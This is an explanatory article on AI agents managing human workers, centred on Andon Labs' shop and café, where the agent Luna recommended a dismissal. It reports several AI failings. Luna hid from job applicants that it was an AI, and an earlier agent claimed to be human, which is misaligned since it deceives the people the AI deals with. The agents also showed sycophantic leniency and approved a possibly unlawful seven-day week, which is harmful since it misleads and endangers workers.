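# AI systems as supervisors of human workers: how instructions, information and authority flow, and how they fail

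## What it means for an AI system to supervise people

An AI supervisor is an AI system that assigns work to people. It may also grade their work, schedule their shifts or recommend dismissing someone, but these tasks are optional. The deploying organisation is the company or person that sets up the system and on whose behalf it acts. AI supervisors grew out of algorithmic management, the use of software to direct, monitor or evaluate workers. Most of that software is far simpler than an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal over many steps by writing messages, using other software and sometimes spending money.

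Suppose a supermarket company puts an AI supervisor in charge of one shop's stockroom. The company gives it a goal (keep chilled food fit to sell and waste little), a feed from the stock records and cold-room thermometers, and a list of what it may order staff to do. When forty crates of yoghurt arrive at 9:40, the AI supervisor messages the clerk on shift to move them from the loading bay into cold room 2 by 10:00. This message is an assignment, an instruction to a particular worker to do a particular task.

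The clerk wheels the first crates over and finds that the dial on the door reads 11 degrees. A sensor has failed, so the AI supervisor's feed still shows 4. The clerk could follow her instructions and carry on. She could also put the crates in cold room 1 on her own initiative, which would be an override, meaning a worker's or manager's departure from what the AI supervisor instructed or recommended. Instead she sends back the reading with a question. The AI supervisor has the power to redirect crates, so it changes the assignment to cold room 1. But cold room 2 already holds a day's supply of milk, and the company lets only the shop manager decide whether to throw food away, so the AI supervisor forwards the reading to her. This is escalation, the passing of a question, objection or decision to a person with the power to settle it. The manager looks, throws away the milk and calls an engineer,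 and the clerk reports that the yoghurt is in cold room 1.

Now suppose the manager is busy and approves every disposal the AI supervisor proposes without checking the cold room. She still has formal authority, the recognised right to decide, but real authority, which is effective control over the decision, has passed to the software without any change in the rules. Accountability, the duty to answer for a decision and bear its consequences, need not follow either kind of authority. If the clerk had followed the instruction and a customer had fallen ill, people would have questioned the clerk, the manager and the company, whereas the AI supervisor has no wages that could be docked as a penalty.

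Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind make the same separation in more general terms. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, they argue that delegating a job means handing over responsibility and authority as well as dividing up the work, which raises the question of who answers for the result. Between humans, they write, authority and responsibility normally go together. When an AI system delegates, someone has to link the two deliberately, or responsibility becomes so diffuse that nobody can tell who is at fault.

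### Three kinds of arrangement

The stockroom could run on quite different technology, and the difference matters most at the moment when the clerk finds the warm room.

Dispatch software is the oldest form of AI supervision. A ride-hailing or logistics system uses fixed rules or statistical prediction to assign jobs to available people, and it also orders the jobs and sets the performance measures. Tomašev and colleagues treat these systems as the present-day form of AI-to-human delegation, and they cite a growing literature that links them to stress, health risks and worse jobs. Workers can usually do little more than accept or decline a job, scan an item or mark a task as done. With such a system, the clerk would have had to find a person to tell about the warm room, unless the software had a button for reporting it. There is usually a person to tell. The European Parliament's research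 service, EPRS (2025), concluded that most current algorithmic management assists human managers and does not fully automate their decisions, although it often makes the work more intense.

AI agents that manage employees through conversation are newer. Fortune (2026) reported that one such agent hired two full-time workers at a San Francisco shop, though the start-up Andon Labs formally employs them. Such an agent can take in a report that its designers did not foresee, and it can answer when a worker asks why. But because the agent gives the instruction, the reason for it and the assurance that all is well in the same fluent prose, the worker may have no quick way to tell a good reason from an invented one.

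An agent can also hire strangers for single tasks through a marketplace such as RentAHuman. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* (Becher, 2026) describes how software there picks a person by location and hourly rate, and releases payment once it has accepted proof of the job. The worker has no colleagues to ask and no earlier assignments to compare this one with. The organisation deploying the agent may be a single person, and it is much less clear than in a shop or depot whether a worker with an objection has anyone to take it to.

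### Assistant, arbiter, manager

Besides technology, these systems can be sorted by who decides and who has to answer for the decision. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) does this from the workers' side. It draws on interviews with 16 people in the United States who had each used a workplace AI system regularly for at least three months: six physicians, five bank staff, and five people in a group labelled "management", who ranged from crew members at a chain to a recruiting director. Each interview took about an hour and a half at the person's workplace. Participants described their day with the system, demonstrated it, and then discussed its drawbacks, their workarounds and what they wished it would tell them.

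The researchers tagged the transcripts with 102 codes, and a second person independently coded a subset. Their coding agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.86), which is evidence that the codes were clearly defined. This agreement is not evidence for the three roles the study is known for, because the team derived those later by comparing the three fields and asking who issued the decision, who could contest it, who had to explain it and who bore the consequences.

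In healthcare, AI software assisted physicians by flagging anomalies on scans or suggesting diagnoses, and the physicians made the decisions and were responsible for them. Physicians wanted help checking the software's output. One radiologist wished the software would warn him when a scan's slice thickness or angle made its reading less reliable. The systems showed experts and trainees the same screen, although experts wanted short signals they could weigh quickly and trainees needed reasoning they could learn from.

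In finance, the AI acted as an arbiter. Automated underwriting approved or refused the loan, and a banker then explained the decision to the customer in person, though the banker had not made it and often could not see the reasons for it. One loan officer could not tell two friends in very similar situations why the system had approved one and refused the other. Bankers wanted explanations they could pass on, especially which changes to the application would alter the result. They also wanted a way to add context, such as that a bankruptcy had followed a natural disaster.

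In the manager role, the one that corresponds to an AI supervisor, the system's output was the default, and people had to justify departing from it. A recruiting director said his team usually went with the AI's recommendation: "If you disagree, you have to explain yourself to the team." He kept formal authority over hiring but lost much of the real authority. A person can check the recommendation, think it wrong and still let it stand to avoid having to explain the disagreement. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of doing one's own checking, is another possible explanation, but his account doesn't require it.

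Workers under such a system also had a complaint that explaining any single decision could not resolve. A crew member at a multinational chain wanted to know why the scheduling system kept putting the same colleague at the bar. Workers who see one assignment at a time cannot tell whether the system allocates good and bad stations fairly, by speed or by some other criterion, because the pattern appears only over weeks. These workers therefore needed to see the allocation criteria, the data behind them and the pattern over time, and to have some way to challenge that pattern. The crew member also missed the conversations with managers and co-workers that the system had replaced, in which people used to ask questions, bargain over exceptions and learn the job. An assistant that supports a physician leaves those conversations in place, whereas a system that takes over coordination can remove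 the person with whom a worker would have raised the objection.

Even so, workers did not consistently follow the system. The crew member said that staff followed it for a while after each inspection and then went back to doing as they liked. A supply chain analyst was exasperated by the same habit, because one person who ignores the plan disrupts the work of everyone downstream. Both may be right, since the clerk who moves yoghurt into cold room 1 without telling anyone has saved the yoghurt but may have taken space that the next delivery needed.

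Lee and colleagues describe a pattern across these accounts that they call accountability-authority asymmetry, in which workers remain accountable for outcomes after some or all of the decision has passed to the AI. They found it most clearly among the bankers. The idea is useful, but the evidence for it is thin in places. The evidence on each role came almost entirely from one field, as the researchers acknowledge, so it is unclear how much of what bankers wanted comes from having an AI arbiter and how much from working in a bank. The findings on the manager role rest on five people, two of whom used software that only made recommendations. Although the paper's title uses the word "agent", the systems were scheduling, underwriting, scan-reading and decision-support tools, and none appears to have been an agent that gives employees orders in conversation. The researchers cite separate work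 on AI agents that stand in for managers, which found that workers accepted them as a supplement to a human manager's communication but not as a substitute for it.

### How common such systems are

The large figures quoted for AI supervision of workers mostly describe dispatch and rostering software. The best known come from *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a survey by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mainly high-income countries. It covered more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The survey lists 15 uses of software, of which four give instructions (allocating schedules, allocating activities, allocating clients and providing task instructions), seven monitor workers and four evaluate them. A firm with at least one of the 15 counts as an adopter.

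Two newer surveys questioned workers. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research arm, ran one in 2024 and 2025 and reported the results in *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025). In Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*, the centre's researchers gave the sample as 70,316 people across all EU member states. The EU agency Eurofound ran the other, a 2024 survey of working conditions, and summarises it in *A new world of work*.

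| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Managers | Firm has at least one of the 15 tools | US 90%, four European countries 79%, Japan 40% |
| OECD | Managers | Firm has at least one tool that instructs workers | US about 90%, four European countries 69%, Japan 25% |
| Joint Research Centre | EU workers | A system automatically allocates the worker's schedule / tasks | 24% / 21% |
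| Eurofound | European workers | A computer programme sets working times / allocates tasks, "to a large or some extent" | 10% / 16% |

The figures drop from the top of the table to the bottom mostly because the researchers counted different things. The OECD counts a firm if one department uses one tool. Its definition includes collecting data on workers without processing it, so an electronic time clock would seem to qualify, and the OECD attributes the high rates to this breadth. Breadth does not explain everything, since 76% of American managers reported ten or more of the 15 tools, compared with the three to five typical in Europe. Still, the workers' answers are the better guide to how many people take direction from software. Even these differ by more than a factor of two on scheduling, and EPRS warns that EU-wide surveys measure adoption inconsistently. An earlier exploratory survey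 came closer to the stockroom case by asking specifically about instructions. The Joint Research Centre's *Algorithmic management and digital monitoring of work* reports that 4% of the German workers and 11% of the Spanish workers in the sample followed automated instructions or directions.

None of these figures distinguishes an AI agent that runs a team from a program that fills in a rota. The OECD notes that the tools it covers are "not necessarily AI-powered", and the Joint Research Centre's definition includes algorithms with or without AI. The figure of 90% of American firms having algorithmic management therefore tells us almost nothing about how many have an AI supervisor in the conversational sense. Polls on attitudes don't measure this either, though they suggest some reluctance. eWeek's *85% Reject an AI Boss* reports that 80% of the 1,397 American adults Quinnipiac University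 polled in March 2026 would be unwilling to work under an AI supervisor that assigned tasks and schedules.

The worry about who answers for mistakes carries over from the older software. In the OECD survey, the most common concern among managers who already used these tools, and who were nominally in charge, was unclear accountability after a wrong decision (28%), just ahead of being unable to follow the software's logic (27%).

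### Four questions for the designer

Whoever sets up an AI supervisor has to settle four things before the first assignment goes out.

An employer has to decide which orders an AI supervisor may give. The supermarket company let the AI supervisor order crates moved but left decisions about disposal to the manager. It would also need to decide who may give orders that fall between these, such as asking the clerk to stay late or to enter a room with a faulty door. If the manager has a power on paper but never uses it, the software has that power in practice.

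*What must the AI supervisor tell the worker?* The clerk caught the fault because she happened to glance at a dial. If the assignment had stated the maximum temperature, checking it would have been part of the job. Tomašev and colleagues propose that every specification state roles, resource limits, how often to report progress, and how much freedom the person has in carrying out the task.

Workers need a way to send the system readings, questions and refusals, as well as confirmation that a task is done. If the system had accepted only a tick for "done", its record would have shown forty crates delivered on time. Tomašev and colleagues would also set the terms of monitoring before work starts. They want the agreement to protect the worker as rigorously as the delegator, with compensation for cancelled tasks and room to renegotiate when circumstances change.

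A human reviewer examines the AI supervisor's decisions and can change them. The shop manager qualifies if she has the time, the information and a reason to examine them, but not merely because she is on the premises. In the interviews by Lee and colleagues, one crew member described a weekly visitor, but that person checked whether the staff followed the system rather than reviewing its decisions.

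## A shop and a café run by AI managers

Since the spring of 2026 the start-up Andon Labs has run two small businesses in which an AI agent hires the staff, sets their shifts and tells them what to do. An agent called Luna manages Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that sells books, candles, prints and games, and one called Mona manages Andon Café in Stockholm. In July one of the shop's employees lost their job on Luna's recommendation. Andon Labs believes this was the first such case under an AI boss. The logs show that Luna tolerated nearly everything until a person told it to look up its own rules, although headlines such as The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) suggested a ruthless machine.

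### Project Vend and the set-up

Andon Labs first tried the idea on a smaller scale in Project Vend, run with the AI company Anthropic, in which an agent called Claudius kept a shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Claudius lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs used newer models, rewrote the instructions and added tools, but did not train a model specially for shopkeeping. Revenue improved and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared, but Claudius remained naive about contracts and impostors.

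Andon Labs reported in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that its agents regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit, and that none had made a meaningful profit even though staff often stepped in. One agent offered credits at its happy-hour price, which amounted to a loan on terrible terms. It seemed to give more weight to the "trust" score that a customer had asked it to include in every message. This weakness helps to explain what came later, because an agent that cannot refuse customers bad deals may also accept employees' excuses too easily.

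For Andon Market, the company signed a three-year lease and gave Luna a corporate card, a phone line, an email account, internet access and images from the security cameras. SFist (2026) reported that Luna had to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit, although the founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, did not expect the shop to be lucrative. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours. Particle.news' *AI Bot Luna Runs a San Francisco Store in Live Retail Experiment* reports that Luna directs employees through the messaging app Slack and that customers tell it what they are buying over a corded telephone. The shop opened on 1 April, according to Pirate Wires (2026). Reports of a March opening seem to count from the date of the starting balance.

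Andon Labs is the staff's legal employer and guarantees their pay. In a launch post that Fortune quotes, the company wrote, "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," though it added, "For now." Petersson has said the company would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. Luna could therefore recommend a dismissal, but people kept the formal authority to dismiss staff.

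Luna calls those people "the Board" and escalates problems to them. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post about its own autonomy, Luna claimed to make dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input. Its examples included ordering tinned seafood and changing employees' schedules. It passed a broken checkout tool to the Board at once. Luna also wrote that if the store fails, "it's my failure". But Andon Labs holds the lease and the employment contracts and would bear the loss, so Luna is not accountable in any useful sense. An agent's own description of its independence is weak evidence in any case, and in the summer's logs a staff member regularly directs Luna.

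The models changed over time, so an incident from April and one from July may not reflect the same software. The Next Web's report on the dismissal says Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, as SFist reported at the opening. But Andon Labs' own announcement, reproduced in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*, names the newer Claude Opus 4.8, and the company is better placed to know. The café runs on Google's Gemini, according to the Associated Press report in Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. It started with a budget of a little over $21,000, according to UNB's *AI agent runs experimental Stockholm café as experts raise concerns*, and spent much of that on setting up.

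| Business and date | Agent | Model | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one | Claudius | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Lost money |
| Project Vend, phase two | Claudius | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Few loss-making weeks |
| Andon Market, April 2026 | Luna | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Started with $100,000 |
| Andon Market, at the dismissal | Luna | Claude Opus 4.8 | $61,186 left by August |
| Andon Café, May 2026 | Mona | Google's Gemini | Under $5,000 left of more than $21,000 |

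### Hiring without saying who was hiring

Luna started recruiting within five minutes of being switched on, according to Claw Times, a minor site that relays NBC News and Andon Labs' post. It opened accounts on LinkedIn, Indeed and Craigslist, wrote a job description and drew more than 100 applications. It held about 20 interviews over Google Meet with its camera off. The Next Web describes phone interviews of five to 15 minutes, after which some applicants received offers without a second conversation. Luna rejected computer science students who applied out of curiosity because they lacked retail experience.

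Luna did not always tell applicants that they were talking to an AI unless they asked. When Andon Labs questioned this, Luna defended it, writing that the AI management was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing" because it would "likely deter good applicants". Luna was therefore withholding the fact deliberately, to help staff the shop. Answering truthfully when asked does little to protect applicants, because someone with no reason to suspect that the interviewer is software will not think to ask.

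Luna also set the pay. The magazine Success reports that the women Luna hired got $2 an hour less than the man. Three employees are too few to tell whether Luna treated women differently or whether experience, hours or bargaining explain the gap. Even at a company this small, Andon Labs would be responsible for any unfair pay.

Pirate Wires reports three hires before the dismissal, including a part-timer who had been there from the start, which is consistent with earlier reports of two full-time workers. Fortune reports that the lead agent at the Stockholm café posted the job listings, screened the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers.

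### Rotas, leave and late arrivals

Luna made its first serious mistake with staff on the shop's second day, or on opening day according to some reports. Nobody was due to work, and Luna, which had lost the rota, emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. On another occasion, Moneywise reports, it arranged for a technician and an Andon Labs staff member to be at the shop early on a Sunday, when the staff member was not scheduled to work.

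Luna could be strict about behavior it could see. When it saw an employee checking a phone during a slow hour in security camera footage, it added a rule on phones for all staff to the employee handbook. A human manager might have overlooked the incident or just spoken to the employee.

Luna and Mona together approved all 26 requests for time off that they received, and gave no warning for any of 27 unexcused late arrivals. These counts come from Andon Labs, via the Japanese site TechFeed's summary of an article in The Decoder. All 26 requests may have been reasonable, so approving them was not necessarily bad management, but the lack of any warnings for lateness is harder to defend.

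Approving a request can also harm the worker who made it. TechFeed reports that Luna approved a seven-day working week, which may have breached California labour law. Working seven consecutive days there can entitle a worker to premium pay, which Andon Labs would have owed as the employer. Limits on working time exist partly because people will ask for more hours than are good for them. A supervisor that approves every request removes that protection, even if the employee is glad of the hours.

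The café staff noticed the worst purchasing mistakes. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the opening weeks, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches, to avoid fresh ones going off. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf that customers could see and called it the Hall of Shame. They had the standing to object and were confident enough to make fun of the system, but new or frightened staff might have tried cooking the eggs in the oven as Mona suggested.

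The shop had a different problem in June, when John Torous and Jill Noorily, two members of a digital psychiatry division at a Boston hospital, visited and tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline. The employee Andon Labs had put in the shop could not take cash, a card or a payment by app, because nobody had authorised them to. The sale then took about two weeks of emails, with failed payment links and contradictory instructions, and the mugs arrived broken.

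### How the dismissal happened

Andon Labs published its account on 14 August, the same day TIME reported the case in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026). The dismissal happened in July, according to The Indian Express article *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US*, which relays TIME's reporting.

Andon Labs asked Luna whether the shop had any basic workplace rules. It had none, so Luna wrote a full handbook on the spot. According to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*, three unexcused late arrivals within a rolling 30 days could bring a formal written warning, and further lateness after a warning could lead to reduced hours or dismissal. TechFeed dates the handbook to six days before Luna hired the employee.

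That employee then came late to 17 of 23 shifts. On one Sunday, working alone, the employee opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna excused each incident as it came. When told one morning to expect the employee at about 10:45, Luna answered "no problem at all" and added that the shop would open whenever the employee got there. The employee clocked in at 11:08. Luna formally recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other 11 go without comment. TechFeed also lists other problems, including personal snacks bought on the company card, ignored instructions and an unattended shop floor.

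The handbook existed throughout, but Luna was not using it. A language model works from a limited stretch of text at any moment, and nothing outside that text affects what it writes. An agent can keep older documents in storage, but something has to prompt it to search for them. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts*, Andon Labs names poor memory as one of the biggest causes of Luna's mistakes, because information sometimes drops out of the text the agent is working from. Each message about a late start therefore reached Luna as a small, isolated problem. An ordinary program comparing clock-in times with the rota would have flagged the third late arrival.

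But poor memory cannot be the whole explanation. Luna knew the employee was late when it wrote "no problem at all", and it had 17 chances to ask whether there was a rule. The habit of pleasing people that Andon Labs had seen in its earlier agents fits this behaviour better, and an agent with that habit may be reluctant to apply a rule even when it remembers it. The two faults are hard to separate because both lead the agent to excuse lateness.

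Luna's next actions suggest this. Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the handbook and, according to TechFeed, for grounds for dismissal. Luna found the rule but proposed only a documented verbal warning, although its handbook allowed a written warning after three late arrivals and this employee had 17. It explained that there was "no prior formal step on file" and offered to go further if Andon Labs thought it was being too soft.

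A staff member at Andon Labs then told Luna that people had already held several formal conversations with the employee outside the system. The staff member mentioned the continuous lateness, said that something seemed to go wrong on every shift, and wrote, "I want you to think about if this is really the right fit." Petersson later admitted to TIME that this was "a leading question". Luna reviewed the whole record and recommended dismissal, citing the lateness, breaches of the spending rules, ignored instructions and general unreliability. It also offered an alternative, a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan.

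Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and chose dismissal. While the dismissal was pending, the employee messaged Luna mid-shift to say they were heading out. Luna answered "STOP, please do not leave" and told them to turn round if they had already stepped outside, because nobody else was working. The front-door camera showed an empty shop with the open sign lit. Luna told the Board that this "reinforces the separation already greenlit". The walk-out came after the decision and did not cause it, although some retellings merge the two. Luna advised dismissing the employee in a conversation, so a person carried it out.

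Reports conflict on whether the employee had any warning. The Next Web reports that Luna issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months, and Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* gives a similar account. These accounts are hard to reconcile with the log, in which Luna finds no formal step on file, or with Andon Labs' count of late arrivals for which the employee got no warning. The most likely explanation is that people at Andon Labs gave the warnings and did not enter them in Luna's records. TechFeed says that the warnings included a written one, but the other accounts mention only conversations. The difference matters because the handbook made a warning the step before dismissal.

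If that reconstruction is right, the failure was only partly Luna's. A human supervisor was giving the employee warnings while the AI supervisor was telling them not to worry. A worker who gets both messages can reasonably believe the one that arrives that morning. Such leniency may feel kind, but it leaves the worker badly informed about how close they are to losing the job.

It is also unclear what changed Luna's recommendation, because the staff member gave it a new fact and a strong hint in the same exchange. The fact alone could justify the change, since the handbook allowed dismissal for lateness that continued after a warning, but the hint alone could also have produced it, given how readily these agents go along with what people seem to want. Andon Labs could separate the two by replaying the exchange with only the fact, and then with only the hint. The case shows that Luna would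 endorse a dismissal that a person had steered it towards, but not whether it would ever start one itself. Andon Labs conceded much of this in its own post, calling the dismissal "a single event" in which it had to remind Luna to act.

### The replays

Andon Labs tested whether the result depended on the model by running the same scenario three times on each of seven models. Four recommended dismissal in all three runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did, and Andon Labs has not explained why. After a user on X predicted that the older GPT-4o would not have dismissed the employee, the company tested that model and got a dismissal in 20% of runs. TechFeed reports that the more capable models chose dismissal more consistently, and notes that GPT-4o had a reputation for agreeing with its users too readily.

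The company summed this up as "most models would have done the same". Four out of seven is a thin majority, and three runs give little information about any single model. A model that recommends dismissal half the time has a one-in-eight chance of doing so in all three runs, and the same chance of never doing so. The difference between the four models and GPT-5.6 Terra is probably real, but the true rates could be far from 100% and zero. The replays also start from a situation that people had set up, in which somebody had already raised the question of the employee's future. They therefore measure how models answer that question, not whether they would raise it themselves, which Luna failed to do.

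The GPT-4o result fits poorly with the idea that agreeable models simply follow the boss's hints, since following Andon Labs' hints would have meant recommending dismissal more often. GPT-4o may have been agreeable toward the employee as well, or it may have been less able to draw a conclusion from a long record. The published figures are not enough to decide between these explanations.

Luna looked for a replacement and found an applicant with several warning signs, including frequent changes of job. Andon Labs replayed this decision too, and the seven models recommended hiring in all 21 runs, reading the job changes as broad experience. When reminded of how the last employee had behaved, they recommended checking references first in 18 of the 21 runs. But they seem to have learned only a little from that experience. Luna could not reach any of the referees but still gave the applicant a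 paid trial shift and then recommended hiring again, as the models did in 17 of the 21 replays. The applicant was turned down only when Andon Labs made one confirmed reference a condition of hiring.

So the models could state the right precaution and then recommend going ahead without it. This is more worrying than forgetting a handbook, because the precaution was in the conversation only a few steps earlier. It also means that better memory alone would not have fixed Luna's hiring. A fixed condition imposed by a person stopped the hire.

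### Money, interests and the people in the shop

Several reports treat the shop's finances as part of the dismissal story. The OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, links the dismissal to "significant financial losses" in its headline. The figure behind this, $61,186, is the balance left in the account in August, not the loss. The account had fallen by $38,814 in about five months, partly because of spending on stock and setting up the shop. Petersson blames Luna's management style and business decisions for part of the decline, but nothing in the record suggests that dismissing one person caused it. If the employee's lateness was costing the shop sales, keeping them would have cost more than dismissing them.

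Andon Labs has a stake in how people interpret these events. The company describes its business on its Y Combinator recruiting page, *Andon Labs*, as building "Safe Autonomous Organizations without humans in the loop". A dramatic first for an AI boss is good publicity for such a company, and Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, wrote that the shop had no clear purpose except to market the start-up. But Andon Labs also published details that make its agent look incompetent and its own staff member look pushy, which a plain advertisement would have left out. The logs are probably reliable about what they contain, but the company chose which episodes to publish, and nobody outside it has audited the full record.

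There is also no shop with a human manager to compare with Luna's. Petersson said a person "would have fired this person much earlier", and used this to argue that the dismissal was ethical. His claim is plausible, but many human managers avoid confrontation, and one shop with three employees is too small a sample to show how AI supervisors behave in general. An ordinary employer may also not have a team of researchers reading the logs. Without one, both the employee who arrived late and an AI supervisor with worse faults than leniency might have stayed in their jobs much longer. Petersson expects the leniency to pass. He told TIME that developers increasingly train models to be "more ruthless" in following goals, and that combining this with the power to dismiss people might produce a future nobody wants.

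Luna's employees have different views of it. The part-timer who spoke to Pirate Wires called the work "the easiest job I've ever had" and his supervisor "a damn near non-entity". The dismissal had not unsettled him, since he had found his former colleague unreliable and strange to work with. He worried more about whether the shop would ever make money. Felix Carson, another employee, found the arrangement disgusting and told TIME he was there because he needed a job, according to Profile's *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*. Carson agreed that Luna was lenient and that a human manager would probably have acted sooner. But he objected to having an AI boss at all, which a better memory or a firmer manner would not resolve. He also hoped the idea would not spread to other workplaces.

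The dismissed employee's side is missing. TIME asked the employee for comment and got no reply. It also agreed with Andon Labs not to name the employee.

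## Deciding which powers the AI supervisor holds

A supervisor holds several powers, and a company can give some of them to software and keep the rest. The seven that matter most to workers are assigning tasks, scheduling shifts, setting the pace, evaluating work, setting pay, disciplining people and dismissing them. Luna, the agent at Andon Market, had full power to assign tasks and schedule shifts. It also set wages, but it could only recommend a dismissal.

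### Seven powers at three settings

For each power, a company can let the AI supervisor recommend, decide subject to veto, or decide outright. A recommendation has no effect until a person acts on it. A decision subject to veto takes effect unless a person stops it before a deadline. An outright decision takes effect at once, and anyone who disagrees has to get it reversed. If the manager is off sick or behind on her messages, a recommendation waits, but either kind of decision takes effect.

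The right setting depends on how easily the company could undo a mistake, how badly a mistake would hurt the worker, and how much of the relevant information reaches the AI supervisor. Tomašev and colleagues put particular weight on reversibility, and want tighter control over tasks whose effects nobody can undo, such as a financial trade, than over drafting an email. Information matters even when a decision is easy to undo. For example, a picker sent to another aisle can easily be moved back, but software with no record of the picker's bad knee may make the same mistake forty times a day.

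The table gives one reasonable division of powers for a warehouse with twelve workers, two shifts and one manager. The AI supervisor receives the order queue, the clock-in records, the log from the workers' handheld scanners and whatever people type to it. The division is a design judgement that no study has tested as a whole, and the law may reserve some of these powers for people.

| Power | If the AI supervisor gets it wrong | Data it has and lacks | It decides | It decides subject to veto | It recommends |
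|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assign | Manager can reassign in minutes; little harm unless the task is dangerous | Has orders and scans; lacks injuries and blocked aisles | Ordinary picking and packing | Moving someone to another area for a whole shift | Heavy lifts, work at height, areas with a reported fault |
| Schedule | Hard to undo once a shift starts; affects sleep, childcare and income | Has contracts and stated availability; lacks the reasons behind them | Swaps both workers asked for, within limits on hours | The weekly rota, published two weeks ahead | Short-notice changes, overtime, cuts in hours |
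| Set pace | Manager can lower a target, but an injury may be permanent | Has items per hour; lacks fatigue and awkward loads | Lowering a target | Raising it within a range that staff have tried and accepted | Raising it further |
| Evaluate | Manager can correct a score until someone acts on it | Has errors and times; lacks causes and help given to colleagues | Counting errors and showing the worker the count | A weekly summary that the worker can dispute first | Any rating that affects pay or a job |
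| Set pay | Company can repay a shortfall, but the rent may already be late | Has hours and rates; lacks what people said when they were hired | Calculating wages from agreed rates | Bonuses under a published formula | Starting pay, raises, new rates |
| Discipline | A warning stays on file and supports the next one | Has lateness; lacks reasons and private conversations | Nothing | Nothing | Any warning, with the full record attached |
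| Dismiss | Lost wages and a damaged reputation; reinstatement may take months or years | Has only what people entered | Nothing | Nothing | A summary of the evidence on both sides |

Most rows split a power across more than one setting. The AI supervisor may lower a picking target alone but needs a person's agreement to raise it much, because a target that is too low loses the company some output, while one that is too high can injure a worker's back. Granting a worker's request can also be unsafe. Luna approved a seven-day working week because an employee asked for it, which is why the warehouse's rule on shift swaps limits hours.

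A power the AI supervisor holds can also have the effect of one it was denied. A supervisor that may not dismiss anyone can cut a worker's shifts until the worker leaves, and one that may not discipline can send the same person to work in the freezer every day. This can happen without any intent to punish. If the software gives the best shifts to the fastest pickers, a slow picker loses income through scheduling, even though the company meant to leave pay decisions to people. So the company also needs to limit how scheduling and task assignment can affect workers, for example by guaranteeing minimum hours and rotating unpleasant work.

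Evaluation is the power that most easily grows into others, because a score is harmless until someone uses it to make a decision, and the decision then depends on how good the score was. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System (2026)* tests 18 language models that grade call-centre workers, using 3,000 real transcripts. The test changes something that should not affect the grade, such as a detail of the worker's identity, and measures how often the verdict flips and how much the score changes on average. Before giving an AI the power to evaluate workers, a warehouse could run a small version of this test by swapping names in old performance records and checking whether the ratings change.

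### What workers agree to when they take a job

The table covers what the company should allow, not whether the workers have agreed to it. Simon (1951) drew a distinction that helps with the question of agreement in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, between a sales contract and an employment contract. Under a sales contract, a person promises one specified piece of work for a price, whereas under an employment contract, the worker accepts a wage and lets the employer choose the work later, from within an agreed range. Simon asked when both sides would rationally prefer an employment contract, and what limits they would put on the employer's authority.

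Suppose the warehouse needs packers on half of all days and unloaders on the other half, but can't predict which it will need on a given day. A day of the right work is worth $200 to the company and a day of the wrong work $120. Packing costs the worker the equivalent of $90 a day in effort and discomfort, and unloading costs $95. A contract for packing alone is worth an average of $160 a day to the company, which leaves $70 to share. If the company can choose the job each morning, the work is worth $200 and costs the worker $92.50 on average, which leaves $107.50. Both sides can gain from the worker's obedience because the company cares a lot which job gets done and the worker hardly minds. But the worker would not clear the top racks without a harness for less than $400. No ordinary wage covers that, so a sensible worker keeps that job out of the agreed range.

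This reasoning does not require a human boss. The worker agrees to take orders from a company, and companies have long given orders through printed rotas and pick lists. On that view, the worker's consent to take orders from the warehouse also covers orders from its AI supervisor, if they fall within the agreed range.

The worker also based his wage on how he expected the employer to choose among the tasks. The figure of $92.50 assumes an even mix of packing and unloading. If the AI supervisor finds that he unloads faster than anyone else and sends him to the loading bay every day, his cost rises to $95, and higher still if he always gets the heaviest lorries. No single order has broken the agreement, but he would have asked for more money had he known. A human supervisor might have done the same, but she would have met him in the canteen, where he could have asked for a week off the lorries.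 A worker's consent to a human employer's orders therefore seems to cover a machine's orders only while the mix of work, the pace and the chance to object stay roughly the same. A company that changes any of these by bringing in software should renegotiate the terms, even if the job description already lists every task.

Direct evidence on this question is thin. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before, giving each nine of 45 scenarios about handing tasks to AI agents. In their written answers, many accepted an agent that did much of the work but wanted people to stay involved, oversee it or have the final say. They were less willing to automate professional tasks than travel or communication. But these respondents were imagining an agent that worked for them, and being willing to let an agent book a flight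 doesn't mean agreeing to let one decide when they start work. The Quinnipiac poll on working under an AI supervisor is more relevant, but it measures willingness to take such a job, and people who already have one may feel they have little choice.

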